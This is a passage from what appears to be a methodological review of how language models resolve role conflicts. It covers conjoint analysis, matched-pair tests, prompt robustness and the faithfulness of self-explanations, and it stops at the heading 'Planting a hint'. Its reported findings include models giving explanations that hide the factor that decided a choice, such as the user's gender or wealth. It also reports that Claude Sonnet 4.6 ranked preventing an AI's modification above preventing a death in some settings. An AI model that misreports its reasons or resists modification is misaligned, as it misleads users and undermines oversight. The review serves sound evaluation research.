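Social scientists have a well-established method for the same problem, *conjoint analysis*, which does not rely on log odds. People choose between options that vary in several ways at once, and the researcher estimates how much each feature affects the choice. Marketing researchers introduced the method in the early 1970s to study consumers. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) adapted it to measure cause and effect in politics.

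If a survey changes an immigrant's name, face and country of birth together, nobody can tell which of them changed people's attitudes. The same problem affects role conflicts. To avoid it, one experiment randomly varied immigration applicants' education, profession, language skills, country of origin and five other attributes. Respondents acted as immigration officials and chose one applicant from each of five pairs. The experiment excluded only implausible combinations, such as a doctor without a college education.

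Their main measure is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), the change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute switches from one value to another, averaged over all the other attributes of both options. Because the experimenter assigns the attributes at random, comparing averages is enough to estimate it. The method works whether people weigh every attribute or decide based on the first one they notice.

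For role conflicts, the AMCE of urgency could be defined as the rise in a role's win rate when its demand goes from level 1 to level 3, averaged over its rivals and their urgency levels. With a β of 1, the rise is 41 percentage points for two evenly matched roles, 30 points if one has a lead of 1.5, and 5 points if one has a lead of 4. If half of a benchmark's pairs were evenly matched and half had a lead of 4, the AMCE would be 23 points. If three quarters had a lead of 4 and the rest were evenly matched, it would be 14. Estimating the AMCE doesn't require assuming a formula, but its value depends on the mix of pairs, so it measures the effect of urgency in a particular benchmark rather than a fixed property of the model.

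Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, raised the more fundamental objection that an AMCE can be positive even when most voters disfavor the attribute, because the average combines the direction of each preference with its intensity. Political scientists often read a positive AMCE as a sign that most voters prefer the attribute.

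The same can happen with one language model and many stories. Suppose that changing "father" to "mother" raises the family role's chance of winning by 5 percentage points in seven stories and lowers it by 50 points in the other three. The average effect is −11.5 points, even though the change raises the chance in most of the stories.

Defenders of the AMCE accept the mathematics but reply that every average effect has this property. They add that in an election the average is often what researchers want, because it equals the attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. Counting how many voters prefer an attribute can also mislead, since most voters might slightly prefer a candidate who is right-handed like themselves without this ever deciding how they vote.

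This seems right but incomplete, and it suggests reporting the AMCE for role conflicts when the question is how often advice would change across a given set of cases. The AMCE doesn't measure how many cases favour one side. That number is hard to get with people because each respondent answers only a few questions. A language model can answer both versions of every story, so the analyst can count how many answers moved each way and measure by how much.

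### Choice models applied to language models

Several recent studies have used these methods on language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. It generated 10,000 scenarios that varied nine factors, including age, gender, social status and species, and calculated an AMCE for each factor. The nine AMCEs formed a profile of each model, and the distance between that profile and the corresponding human one measured how closely the model agreed with people.

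Matching averages is a fairly weak form of agreement. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for human participants in conjoint experiments. The models chose each attribute value roughly as often as people did, but did not consistently reproduce the combinations people chose or the choices of individuals. A model might, for example, have the right average preference for skilled immigrants but the wrong trade-off between skill and country of origin. Likewise, the estimated average effect of urgency can be correct while the estimated trade-off between urgency and role is wrong in most pairs.

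*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which gave GPT models a version of the immigration task, shows why researchers still often estimate only average effects. Like the earlier human study, it concentrated on the separate effect of each attribute, although the models' interview answers suggested that some combinations also mattered. With many attributes and several values for each, a formula that included every combination would have so many parameters that it could fit noise. Role conflicts are easier in this respect because an experiment can concentrate on role, urgency and order.

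*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) analysed the choices of AI shopping agents with a conditional logit, the closest model to the extended Bradley–Terry model. A conditional logit extends the same log-odds formula to more than two options. Each product had its own constant, like θ for a role, and the model also had terms for the product's attributes, promotional badges and position on the page. The estimates for GPT-4.1 and for Gemini 2.5 Flash each came from 4,000 sets of products.

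| Prompt | GPT-4.1: effect of first position | Gemini 2.5 Flash: effect of first position |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| Told to ignore position | 1.95 | 0.74 |
| Also told to prioritise price | 1.15 | 0.04 |

An effect of 2.01 means that moving a product from the reference position to the first position multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 7.5. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore position barely reduced this effect. Also telling it to prioritize price lowered the factor to about 3.2, and the same combined instruction nearly eliminated the effect for Gemini. Comparing sales alone could not have isolated the effect of position, because a product might sell well for its quality, its price or its place on the page.

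### Comparing contexts within matched pairs

When the only question is whether two contexts produce different choices, the *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test* can be used without estimating a strength for every role. It compares the two contexts separately within each pair of roles, then adds up the differences. A strong preference in one pair can't be mistaken for an effect of context, because the test never compares one pair's win rate with another's.

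In this invented example, the first role's demand is critical in context 1 and important but can wait in context 2, and nothing else changes. The model answers 20 times in each context.

| Pair | First role's wins, context 1 | First role's wins, context 2 | Wins expected in context 1 if context has no effect | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father–judge | 17 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| Friend–son | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
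| Air traffic controller–mentee | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The expected number is half of the pair's total wins, since both contexts have 20 runs. If context had no effect, the excess would still vary by chance. For a pair with w wins in its 40 runs, the variance of the excess is

V = 20 × 20 × w × (40 − w) / (40² × 39)

This gives variances of 1.92, 2.40 and 0 for the three pairs. The test statistic is the square of the total excess divided by the total variance, or 4.5² / 4.33 = 4.7. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The first two pairs fall below that threshold separately (2.1 and 2.6) but exceed it when combined.

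A related calculation gives the size of the effect. For each pair, the first product is the first role's wins in context 1 times its losses in context 2, and the second is its losses in context 1 times its wins in context 2. If every pair has the same number of runs, the common odds ratio is the sum of the first products divided by the sum of the second. Here it is 3.0, so the more urgent demand tripled the first role's odds of winning. Because the contexts differ by one urgency level, the natural logarithm of this ratio, 1.1, is another estimate of β.

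The controller and the mentee contributed nothing to either result. As in the multilevel model, a unanimous pair provides no evidence for or against an effect of context.

Trhlik and colleagues used the test to compare models' preferences between writing tasks, with 105 pairs of countries instead of pairs of roles. They call it deliberately conservative, partly because they kept only decisions that stayed the same when the options swapped places. The test can also miss real effects because opposite differences cancel, as when a new context helps the father against the judge but hurts the friend against the son by the same amount. This risk is minor for urgency, which has an expected direction, but greater for a change such as writing a news article instead of a video script.

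The test is simple when there is one answer per story, as in RoleConflictBench. It uses the 4,638 matches in which two stories about the same pair of roles have their urgency levels exchanged. If F is the number of matches in which the model picks the more urgent role both times, and A is the number in which it picks the less urgent role both times, the statistic is (F − A)² / (F + A). Matches in which the model picks the same role both times are not counted.

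In a large benchmark, even a small effect can be statistically significant. If the model's choice changed in 2,400 matches, 1,249 changes towards urgency and 1,151 away from it would be enough to pass the 5% threshold, before allowing for three matches sharing each pair of roles. Urgency would raise a role's win rate by only about 2 percentage points on average. The odds ratio or the mean effect should therefore appear next to the test result.

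### A protocol

An experiment of about the same size as RoleConflictBench could estimate all of these quantities. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) provides a precedent for the design. It generated every combination of a set of freelancers' attributes, which removes the correlations between attributes found in real applications, and it notes that language models make such complete designs affordable.

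For role conflicts, the experimenter could choose 200 pairs from about 30 roles, so that each role is paired with about 13 others, including some from its own domain. Each pair gets two plots, with demands that either role could plausibly face. Every plot appears with the demands assigned both ways, at all nine combinations of urgency levels, and with the options in both orders. That makes 72 prompts per pair and 14,400 in total. People who haven't seen the intended levels should rate the urgency of the finished stories before any model is tested on them.

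Adding pairs improves the estimate more than collecting more answers per prompt. If the true effect of urgency varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 200 pairs with one answer per prompt would give the mean effect a standard error of about 2.4 points. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 6.6 points. Asking every question an unlimited number of times would lower this detectable effect only to 5.9 points, whereas using 400 pairs with one answer per prompt would lower it to 4.7.

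Repeated sampling is still useful for measuring how firm individual decisions are. The experimenter can run a few hundred prompts 50 times each at temperature 1, which estimates the probability of choosing A on each prompt with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. Open models don't need repeated sampling because the experimenter can read the probabilities of A and B directly.

A small pilot will identify the unanimous pairs. They should stay in the main experiment, because leaving them out would exaggerate the effect of urgency. They also need a few extra stories with a much stronger cue, which the analyst should report separately. If the language model still chooses a routine task at work over a family member's medical emergency, a ceiling effect is a much less convincing explanation. The analyst should fit the statistical model to 160 of the 200 pairs and test its predictions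 on the other 40.

The experimenter also has to decide in advance what would count against each hypothesis. The 5-point margin here is an example.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Urgency has no effect worth caring about | The 95% confidence interval for its mean effect lies entirely above 5 percentage points |
| The model has no general ranking of roles | Adding roles to the formula clearly improves its predictions for the 40 reserved pairs |
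| Preference outweighs even the largest difference in urgency | In most pairs, the lead is smaller than 2β |
| One ranking and one β describe every pair | Pair-specific terms improve predictions for stories held back from the fitting |

Supporting the first hypothesis requires evidence that the effect of urgency is negligible, not just a failure to detect one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint experiment with people, tested whether a difference was negligible by checking that its whole 90% confidence interval lay within a margin of 5 percentage points. With 200 pairs, the interval for the urgency effect would extend about 3.9 points on each side of the estimate, so only an estimate within about 1 point of zero would pass. Showing that the effect is negligible therefore takes a larger experiment than detecting an effect.

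*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, for example, had defined a demographic difference of less than 0.067 places in a ranking of job applicants as negligible. One of its comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 0.25 places or more, and it failed the test for a negligible effect. With pooled data, the smallest difference it could reliably detect fell to 0.074 places, and the result passed.

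## Do role preferences hold when the wording, the user or the setting changes?

In the published version of their paper, Shin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which role to prioritise in three different wordings, and occupations had the largest share of preference each time. The sensitivity scores were 73.26, 75.77 and 75.38. If GPT-4.1 had put occupations first only when asked "Which role should I prioritise?", its apparent preference for them would have been an effect of the question.

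The broad ranking of social domains therefore seems robust to rewording, but the scores give little information about individual decisions. If GPT-4.1 chose the father over the judge in all nine stories under one wording, and the judge in all nine under another, that pair would score 125 both times. The rise in the score from 73.26 to 75.77 could come from as few as 70 changed answers out of 13,914, though thousands more might have changed and cancelled out. The analyst should report the share of stories that get the same answer under both wordings. Running the original wording twice would give a baseline, because commercial models' answers sometimes vary slightly even at temperature 0.

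### Naming the user

Shin and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 who was asking by opening the question with a phrase such as "As a man". The stories and options stayed the same. The table gives each domain's percentage share of preference, as reported in the first version of the paper.

| User | Family | Occupation | Society | Relationships | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 16.4 | 70.4 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
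| Man | 20.6 | 63.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Woman | 14.0 | 69.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| White | 17.1 | 69.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Black | 17.5 | 69.6 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Asian | 23.2 | 64.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Hispanic | 22.6 | 64.2 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Occupations lead by a wide margin in every row, so the order of the top two domains also holds in this test, but the size of the lead varies with the user. For a family role and an occupation of average strength, the shares imply that the family role wins 19% of the time when the user is unnamed, 25% for a man, 17% for a woman and 27% for an Asian user.

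In the row for men, the family share may have grown only because a few top jobs became weaker. The shares have to add up to 100, so a drop in those jobs would raise the share of every other domain. The results are close to that pattern, with family, society and religion each growing by about a quarter. For Asian and Hispanic users, the family share grew by about 40% while society and relationships shrank, which looks more like an effect on family roles in particular.

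The published version gives different figures. Naming the user as a man raised the family share from 16.3% to 26.7%, and naming the user as a woman raised it to 18.6%, whereas the earlier version reported a decrease for women. The result without a named user barely changed between versions, so the stories probably stayed the same and something about the named-user condition changed, perhaps the exact phrase or the version of GPT-4.1. The change affected the results for men and women similarly, since both family shares were about a third higher than before.

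A neutral phrase such as "As a person" would help separate that common effect from the effect of gender. Any such opening makes the question longer and draws attention to the user as an individual, which might be enough to favour family over work. The published results don't include a neutral phrase. If it had raised the family share to 22%, "man" would add 4.7 points and "woman" would subtract 3.4, the same directions as in the first version. If it had no effect, both genders would raise the share. Testing several neutral phrases would be best, since "As a person" could have an effect of its own.

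Comparing men with women doesn't require such a baseline. The family share was 6.6 points higher for men in the first version and 8.1 points higher in the published one. This is the test's firmest finding. Shin and colleagues attribute the shifts to stereotypes, but the common stereotype associates women with the family, the opposite of GPT-4.1's pattern. Training against that stereotype could have produced the result, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

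Some of the questions also contradicted themselves. For example, a narrator describes himself as a father and then asks, "As a woman, which role should I prioritise?" About a fifth of the benchmark's pairs include a male role such as father, husband or priest, and another fifth include a female one. Repeating the analysis with only neutral roles, such as parent and spouse, would remove the contradiction.

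### Is the user's identity irrelevant?

Shin and colleagues argue that a model that understood the situation would give everyone the same recommendation. This is convincing for race and gender in most of the printed stories, since a Hispanic father has no more reason to attend a school event than a Black father.

Other facts about a user are good reasons to change the advice. For example, "as a single parent" suggests that nobody else can collect the child. In one printed story, a scientist must choose between a rare week with an instrument and the pilgrimage to Mecca, which doctors say may be the last possible. If the user adds that they stopped practising years ago, the model should use that fact.

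A harder case is a model that treats a label such as "Hispanic" as a clue to the user's values. People in some groups may feel stronger obligations to relatives on average, but an average is weak evidence about one user, whom the model can ask. An experimenter could test for this by adding a sentence such as "My family expects me at every gathering, and I agree with them" to half the prompts, with and without the label. If the model uses the label to infer values, the label should matter much less once the sentence states them. If the effect is just as large, the label is influencing the choice in some other way.

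### Changing the task

An assistant often makes choices as part of a larger task, such as writing an article. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the task changes the choice. They compared countries, and later a wide range of outcomes, but not social roles.

The experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has "cooler people", and two had factual answers, namely which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. Each model answered in five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script, and a neutral setting with only the question. In the first four, a line before the options named the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing. Each model received 126,000 prompts, which covered every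 pair of countries in both orders, with 20 repetitions.

For each model and question, the study compared every pair of settings with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. Of the 300 comparisons, 37% were significant at the 5% level (40% for subjective questions and 31% for factual ones). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest number of significant differences, 33 out of 60, and the small Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest, with 15. The study also reworded the prompts and changed the temperature, but only for Llama-3.3-70B.

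| What changed for Llama-3.3-70B | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| The wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Chance alone would make about 5% of the comparisons significant, so temperature had no detectable effect and rewording had little. Thirty comparisons is a small sample, and counting significant results doesn't measure how far the choices moved. Still, the difference between 37% and 10% is probably not due to chance. If a preference holds across three wordings of a question, that is therefore fairly weak evidence that the preference is fixed.

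In a ranking of 15 countries, changing the task moved the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries by an average of 1.9 places on subjective questions, but only 0.4 on factual ones. When writing a video script, all five models shifted towards the poorer countries of the Global South, compared with their own average across settings. Because all five shifted in the same direction, the change is hard to explain as random instability.

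The second experiment compared 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and limits on AI systems. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a score to each outcome with a Thurstonian model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but assumes normally distributed noise. The overall order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three settings.

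They also divided one outcome's score by another's to get an exchange rate, such as how much money is worth one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that gap is inevitable, because random error alone would make the highest and lowest of five estimates differ. Any two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Very large changes, such as the factor of 155 for some pairs with Mistral Small 4, are less informative, because the scale sets "no change" to zero and dividing by a score near zero can turn a tiny shift into a huge one.

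Role preferences might behave the same way, with air traffic controllers ranked far above mentees in every setting while the order of fathers and judges changes between settings. The amount of urgency needed to offset a role preference could also change. If it varied by a factor of 2.5, a preference that one level of urgency could offset in a chat might need two and a half levels in a newspaper column, which is more than RoleConflictBench's scale allows.

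Different answers in different settings are not always mistakes. A model writing a video script may choose what it expects the user to want to say on camera. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a change in the model's preference from a change in its guess about what the user wants. A version of their test for role conflicts should use settings that give no reason to favour either role, such as a chat message and an email. An article for a parenting magazine would be unsuitable because it gives the model a reason to favour parents.

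### Text that should not affect the decision

A stricter test adds material that gives no reason to change the answer. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) placed a short passage before each task and compared the answers with those given without it. They studied workplace decisions, opinions, products and factual claims, but again no conflicts between roles.

In one experiment, eight models made 24 everyday choices for an organisation, each between a more cautious and a less cautious action. When the prompt included no passage about past performance, they took the less cautious action 43% of the time. A passage describing defects or delays lowered this by 25 percentage points on average, and one describing reliable performance raised it by 25. GPT-5.6 Sol changed most, falling from 50% to almost zero after a negative passage.

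A manager might defend some of these shifts, since a story about defects is weak evidence that defects happen. Shifts in the product experiment are harder to defend because each task had one right answer, the cheapest product that met every requirement. The added reviews discussed packaging, appearance and other features outside the requirements. The table shows how much these reviews raised the probability of choosing the wrong product, averaged over five models.

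| Product in the review | Review praised it | Review criticised it |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | +0.2 points | +2.4 points |
| The wrong one | +19.2 points | +17.1 points |

Criticising the wrong product made the models choose it almost as much as praising it did, so their choice depended mainly on which product the review was about. The same effect could distort tests of role conflicts, because a story may contain more words about the father than about the judge. An experimenter could check by adding one irrelevant detail to the same story, either "There are new yellow curtains in the kitchen at home" or "There are new yellow curtains in the office at court". If the models choose the father's role more often with the first sentence than with the second, mentioning a role's surroundings is enough to make them favour it.

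The passages also affected judgments of fact. After reading about everyday activities unrelated to energy, five models accepted nine false claims about wind power more often, by 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. Acceptance of matching true statements rose by 14 points less than acceptance of the false claims, but the models already accepted about 89% of the true statements, which left little room for an increase.

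When Zheng and colleagues told the models to evaluate the material critically, the average effect of the negative accounts fell by about 37%. This was partly because the instruction also made the models more cautious when there was no passage, lowering the rate of the less cautious choice from 43% to 34%. Similarly, a model told to ignore role stereotypes might choose fewer jobs in every story and so appear to respond less to irrelevant details. To check for this, the experimenter has to report the choice rates with and without those details, as well as the difference.

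### Using a preference only where it applies

A model that ignored every added fact would pass these tests but be useless as an adviser. An adviser has to use the facts that matter and ignore the rest, which is harder. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *PairPref* with remembered user preferences, such as a taste for a certain kind of coffee.

The benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and user request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, one user refuses any coffee that isn't single-origin and poured by hand, and asks what to buy at a market stall. The preference should guide the answer if they have enough credit for any drink, but not if they have only enough for the self-serve urn. In half of the pairs, the situation where the preference applies also contains a distracting detail that should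 not change the answer.

The models first chose among four prepared replies, the same four in both situations. One followed the preference, two departed from it, and one was off topic. In a separate test, the models wrote their own answers, and another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged them. The table shows the results for five of the eight models, in percent.

| Model | Preference fits, but model does not choose it | Preference does not fit, but model chooses it | Both choices right | Both written answers right |
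|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 12 | 66 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29 | 15 | 58 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21 | 23 | 58 | 18 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 28 | 20 | 54 | 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 25 | 57 | 24 | 4 |

The same model can make both kinds of mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped the preference in 21% of the cases where it applied and kept it in 23% of those where it didn't. When it wrongly kept the preference, it responded too little to a fact that should have changed its answer. When it wrongly dropped the preference in a situation with a distracting detail, it may have responded too much to that detail, but Lu and colleagues' main results don't separate those cases from the rest.

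A single score for "sensitivity to context" would hide this. Making the model more responsive to everything might correct one mistake and worsen the other. When Lu and colleagues told the models more explicitly that a preference can be true but not apply, Claude Opus 5 wrongly chose the preference in 4% of cases instead of 12%. But seven of the eight models also chose it less often when it did apply.

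For social roles, the evidence that one model makes both mistakes is weaker. GPT-4.1's advice changes with the user's gender, which should rarely matter, and its choices differ widely from those of the urgency-following policy. But urgency isn't always the best reason for choosing a role, so some of the choices that depart from that policy may be sensible.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

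The models did much worse at writing answers than at choosing between them. Depending on the model, both written answers were right in 4% to 18% of pairs, and both showed the preference in 71% to 92%. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply each time, but when it wrote its own answer for the user who could afford only the urn, it advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later.

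The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the scoring rules differ. Lu and colleagues also excluded between 6% and 18% of the pairs because an answer was unusable or offered two alternatives without choosing. Even if all of these counted as successes, no model would get both written answers right in more than about 30% of pairs. A better comparison includes only pairs where the same model had already chosen correctly in both situations. Among these, 72% to 92% of the written pairs still used the preference in both answers.

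A model's multiple-choice answers may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it writes. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers with their open replies to a simulated user when values conflicted. In the open replies, the models moved away from protective values such as harmlessness and towards personal ones such as user autonomy. The study tested values rather than roles, but a ranking of roles from A-or-B questions could also shift in open replies.

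RoleConflictBench could test this by removing the two options and asking, "What should I do?" A human or automatic judge would record which demand the advice puts first. Compromises need their own category because they may be the best advice available in a role conflict, whereas in *PairPref* the situation already determines the answer, so a response that covers both possibilities usually avoids the question. If most open answers were compromises, a role's win rate under forced choice would overstate how much that role's winning matters to users.

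### Playing a role

So far the model has advised someone else, but in *RoleCDE* it plays a character whose values conflict with general moral expectations. For instance, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. This conflict differs from the one between father and judge because no second role competes for the officer's time.

The benchmark in *RoleCDE* has 7,957 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 23,871 dilemmas. (The abstract of the published version gives "nearly 240k", apparently a mistake.) Each model chose an option and explained its choice. A language model then sorted the answers by which side they took and whether they considered the other side. The share of answers that took the character's side ranged from 12.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58.5% for GPT-4.1.

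Most models fell back on approved conduct, but five of the 17 took the character's side more than half the time, so the tendency varies by model. "Follows roles" is also too vague a description. GPT-4.1 leads this table and strongly favours occupations in RoleConflictBench, but neither result predicts the other, since a model could be willing to play a ruthless executive and still advise every real executive to put their children before work.

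For each scenario in *RoleCDE*, GPT-4o first wrote down the moral expectations, then derived values for the character that directly opposed them. Many people who hold these jobs would reject these values. A compliance officer who reports a problem is doing the job well, but the benchmark could count that as abandoning the role. In 32% of the scenarios, at least one of four human annotators did not rate the conflict as significant, and a single group leader then made the final decision.

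The share of choices on the character's side also doesn't measure how much the role instruction changed the model's choices. A model that chooses the profitable option in 40% of dilemmas when playing the character might choose it in 10% without the role, or still in 40%. Giving the model the same dilemmas without the role would show the difference. A rise from 10% to 40% would be a large effect, even though the model still took the moral side in most dilemmas.

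Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, took the character's side least often for technical experts and people in authority, and more often for family members and carers. This might reflect a preference between kinds of role. But a mother's assigned values, such as protecting her child at some cost to others, might also be easier to defend than an engineer's reasons for hiding a fault. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter would have to give both characters the same temptation, such as the chance to hide a mistake of their own that nobody else has noticed.

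## Do the reasons a model gives show what decided its choice?

In RoleConflictBench, each model gives a choice, a short reason, and the human value behind the choice. Shin and colleagues counted the values that GPT-4.1 named. Benevolence makes up 93.4% of the values cited for family roles, and security 49.4% of those cited for occupations. Power, stimulation and hedonism never appear. They conclude that the models have a "flat decision and reasoning process" and cannot resolve conflicts between values.

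These percentages are shares of citations, not of choices. GPT-4.1 cited 16,359 values for 13,914 stories, so some answers cited more than one. If every answer cited at least one, GPT-4.1 cited benevolence in at least 93% of its family choices and security in between 49% and 78% of its occupation choices.

The prompt's list of ten values explains much of this pattern. It defines benevolence as concern for people "with whom one is in frequent personal contact", which nearly describes a family. It defines power as social status and control over people, which would be an odd reason to tell a father to attend a school event.

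A model that always chose the role with the more urgent need could produce the same counts if it cited benevolence whenever the family role won and security whenever the job did. It would give the same reason for each role in every situation, even though the situation decided which role it chose.

In *Conscience conflict?*, Hota and Jokinen sorted 300 written justifications from five models by ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the ethics of care. The dominant theory changed sharply between dilemmas, which they took as a lack of moral coherence. The previous study used similar evidence to make nearly the opposite complaint, that models cite the same values too often. Neither study's count of cited values or theories shows what produced the models' choices.

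Shin and colleagues' format puts the letter A or B before the reason. A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far, so GPT-4.1's explanation can't have produced the answer that came before it. The explanation could still accurately describe what decided the choice, just as a person can sometimes explain a snap decision correctly afterwards.

At least some of GPT-4.1's explanations leave out something important. In one story, a spouse needs help preparing for a family event while a machine at work needs an urgent repair. When the user was a man, GPT-4.1 put the spouse first and cited benevolence. When the user was a woman, it put the machine repairer first because of the "immediate and critical nature of the work emergency". The story was otherwise the same, and GPT-4.1 didn't mention gender in either explanation. On its own, the second explanation looks like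 a good example of responding to urgency.

The examples for race are less consistent. Where the answer changed for Asian and Hispanic users, two printed reasons explicitly cite family duty in Asian cultures. A similar reason appears under white and Black users, probably because of a labelling mistake.

### Checking one reason

An explanation is *faithful* if the factors it cites are the ones that changed the choice. To test this for urgency, the experimenter needs the model's reason and its answer to a matching story with the urgency levels swapped.

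Suppose a lawyer's son has locked himself out of the house in the rain, and the lawyer has a contract to check by next week. In the matching story, the contract needs checking within the hour and the son wants a lift next week. Four hypothetical models all put the role of parent first in the first story.

| | Exchanging urgency flips the choice | Exchanging urgency leaves the choice unchanged |
|---|---|---|
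| Reason mentions urgency | Model F: faithful | Model G: cites a factor that did not decide the choice |
| Reason does not mention urgency | Model H: omits the factor that decided the choice | Model J: faithful about urgency |

The reason Model F gives is that the son is getting wet now and the contract can wait. In the matching story, it puts the lawyer first, so the fact it cited did decide its choice.

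Model G also gives urgency as its reason, but it still puts the parent first when the contract is the urgent demand. Urgency was at most an additional reason for a choice it would have made anyway.

Model H's only stated reason for its first answer is that caring for one's family is benevolent. In the matching story, it switches to the lawyer and cites security. Urgency decided both answers, but neither reason mentions it. Shin and colleagues' prompt encourages this kind of omission because its list of values doesn't include urgency, although some of GPT-4.1's reasons mention it anyway.

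Model J gives the same answer in both stories and the same reason, that a parent's first duty is to their child. This explanation is faithful even though the model's choice doesn't depend on the situation. A user might disagree with the advice but wouldn't be misled about where it came from.

An experimenter can classify only one reason from each matched pair, so judging a model takes many pairs. Suppose 50 of 100 choices flip, and the model mentioned urgency in 40 of those 50 and in 20 of the other 50. The gap between 80% and 40% shows that the reasons carry some information about which choices flip. A model that mentioned urgency every time would score 100% on the choices that flip, but also 100% on the rest, so its reasons would not help distinguish them.

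*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) identifies this loophole in an earlier test and recommends measures that take both rates into account. One is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. It is 0.41 in this example, but would fall to 0.24 if only 10 of the 100 choices flipped and the two rates stayed the same. Two roles could therefore get different scores just because choices for one of them, such as the air traffic controller, rarely flip. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this.

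Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models by inserting single words into short texts. One model was almost certain that a description of a man sweeping the ground didn't settle whether he was outdoors. When the researchers added "greyish" before "building", the model became 94% sure that the description implied he was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention the word. Larger models generally gave more faithful explanations on all of the study's measures.

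### Checking every fact in a question

With the table, an experimenter can test a factor they already suspect. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to check many factors at once. It uses the word "concept" for each fact in a question, such as the ages or genders of two job candidates.

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question and suggests other values for them.
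2. The helper rewrites the question with one concept removed or replaced, and tries to keep everything else the same.
3. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The shift in its answers measures the concept's causal effect.
4. The helper reads the explanations and records how often they imply that the concept influenced the answer.
5. The analyst correlates the causal effects with these citation rates across the question's concepts. The result is the faithfulness score, which can range from −1 to 1.

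The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the shift. It is zero when the answers don't change and grows quickly as the answers before and after the edit differ more. If a model picks one of two options 90% of the time, an edit that lowers this to 80% has an effect of 0.04, and one that lowers it to 50% has an effect of 0.51. Because 50 answers are a small sample, a multilevel model combines evidence from similar concepts in different questions.

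One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, then asks which is "generally incompetent". The models almost always chose the third option, that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: causal effect | GPT-3.5: share of explanations citing it | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
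| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answer most, but GPT-4o never cited it as a reason. It always cited what the men were doing, which barely affected the answer. GPT-4o had said that the question was too ambiguous to answer, but when the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often named the man who had asked for help with the measurements, even though the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught GPT-4o not to judge people when a social group is mentioned.

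The plain correlation for GPT-4o in this table is −0.50. The published score is −0.34 (90% interval −0.92 to 0.28) because the multilevel model pulls it towards the average. Three concepts are too few to score one question precisely. The next table gives averages over 30 questions of each kind, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
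| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but all the averages are positive, so the explanations contained some truth. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social bias questions, yet its explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training. This difference also matters, because someone using a model to choose between job applicants might reasonably prefer explanations that hide the effect of safety training to ones that hide social bias.

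For role conflicts, the concepts would include each demand's urgency, the narrator's gender and whether someone else can help. Matton and colleagues' method could then show whether different facts decide the choice in different stories, even when the stated reason is always "benevolence". Shin and colleagues' counts can't show this.

### Planting a hint

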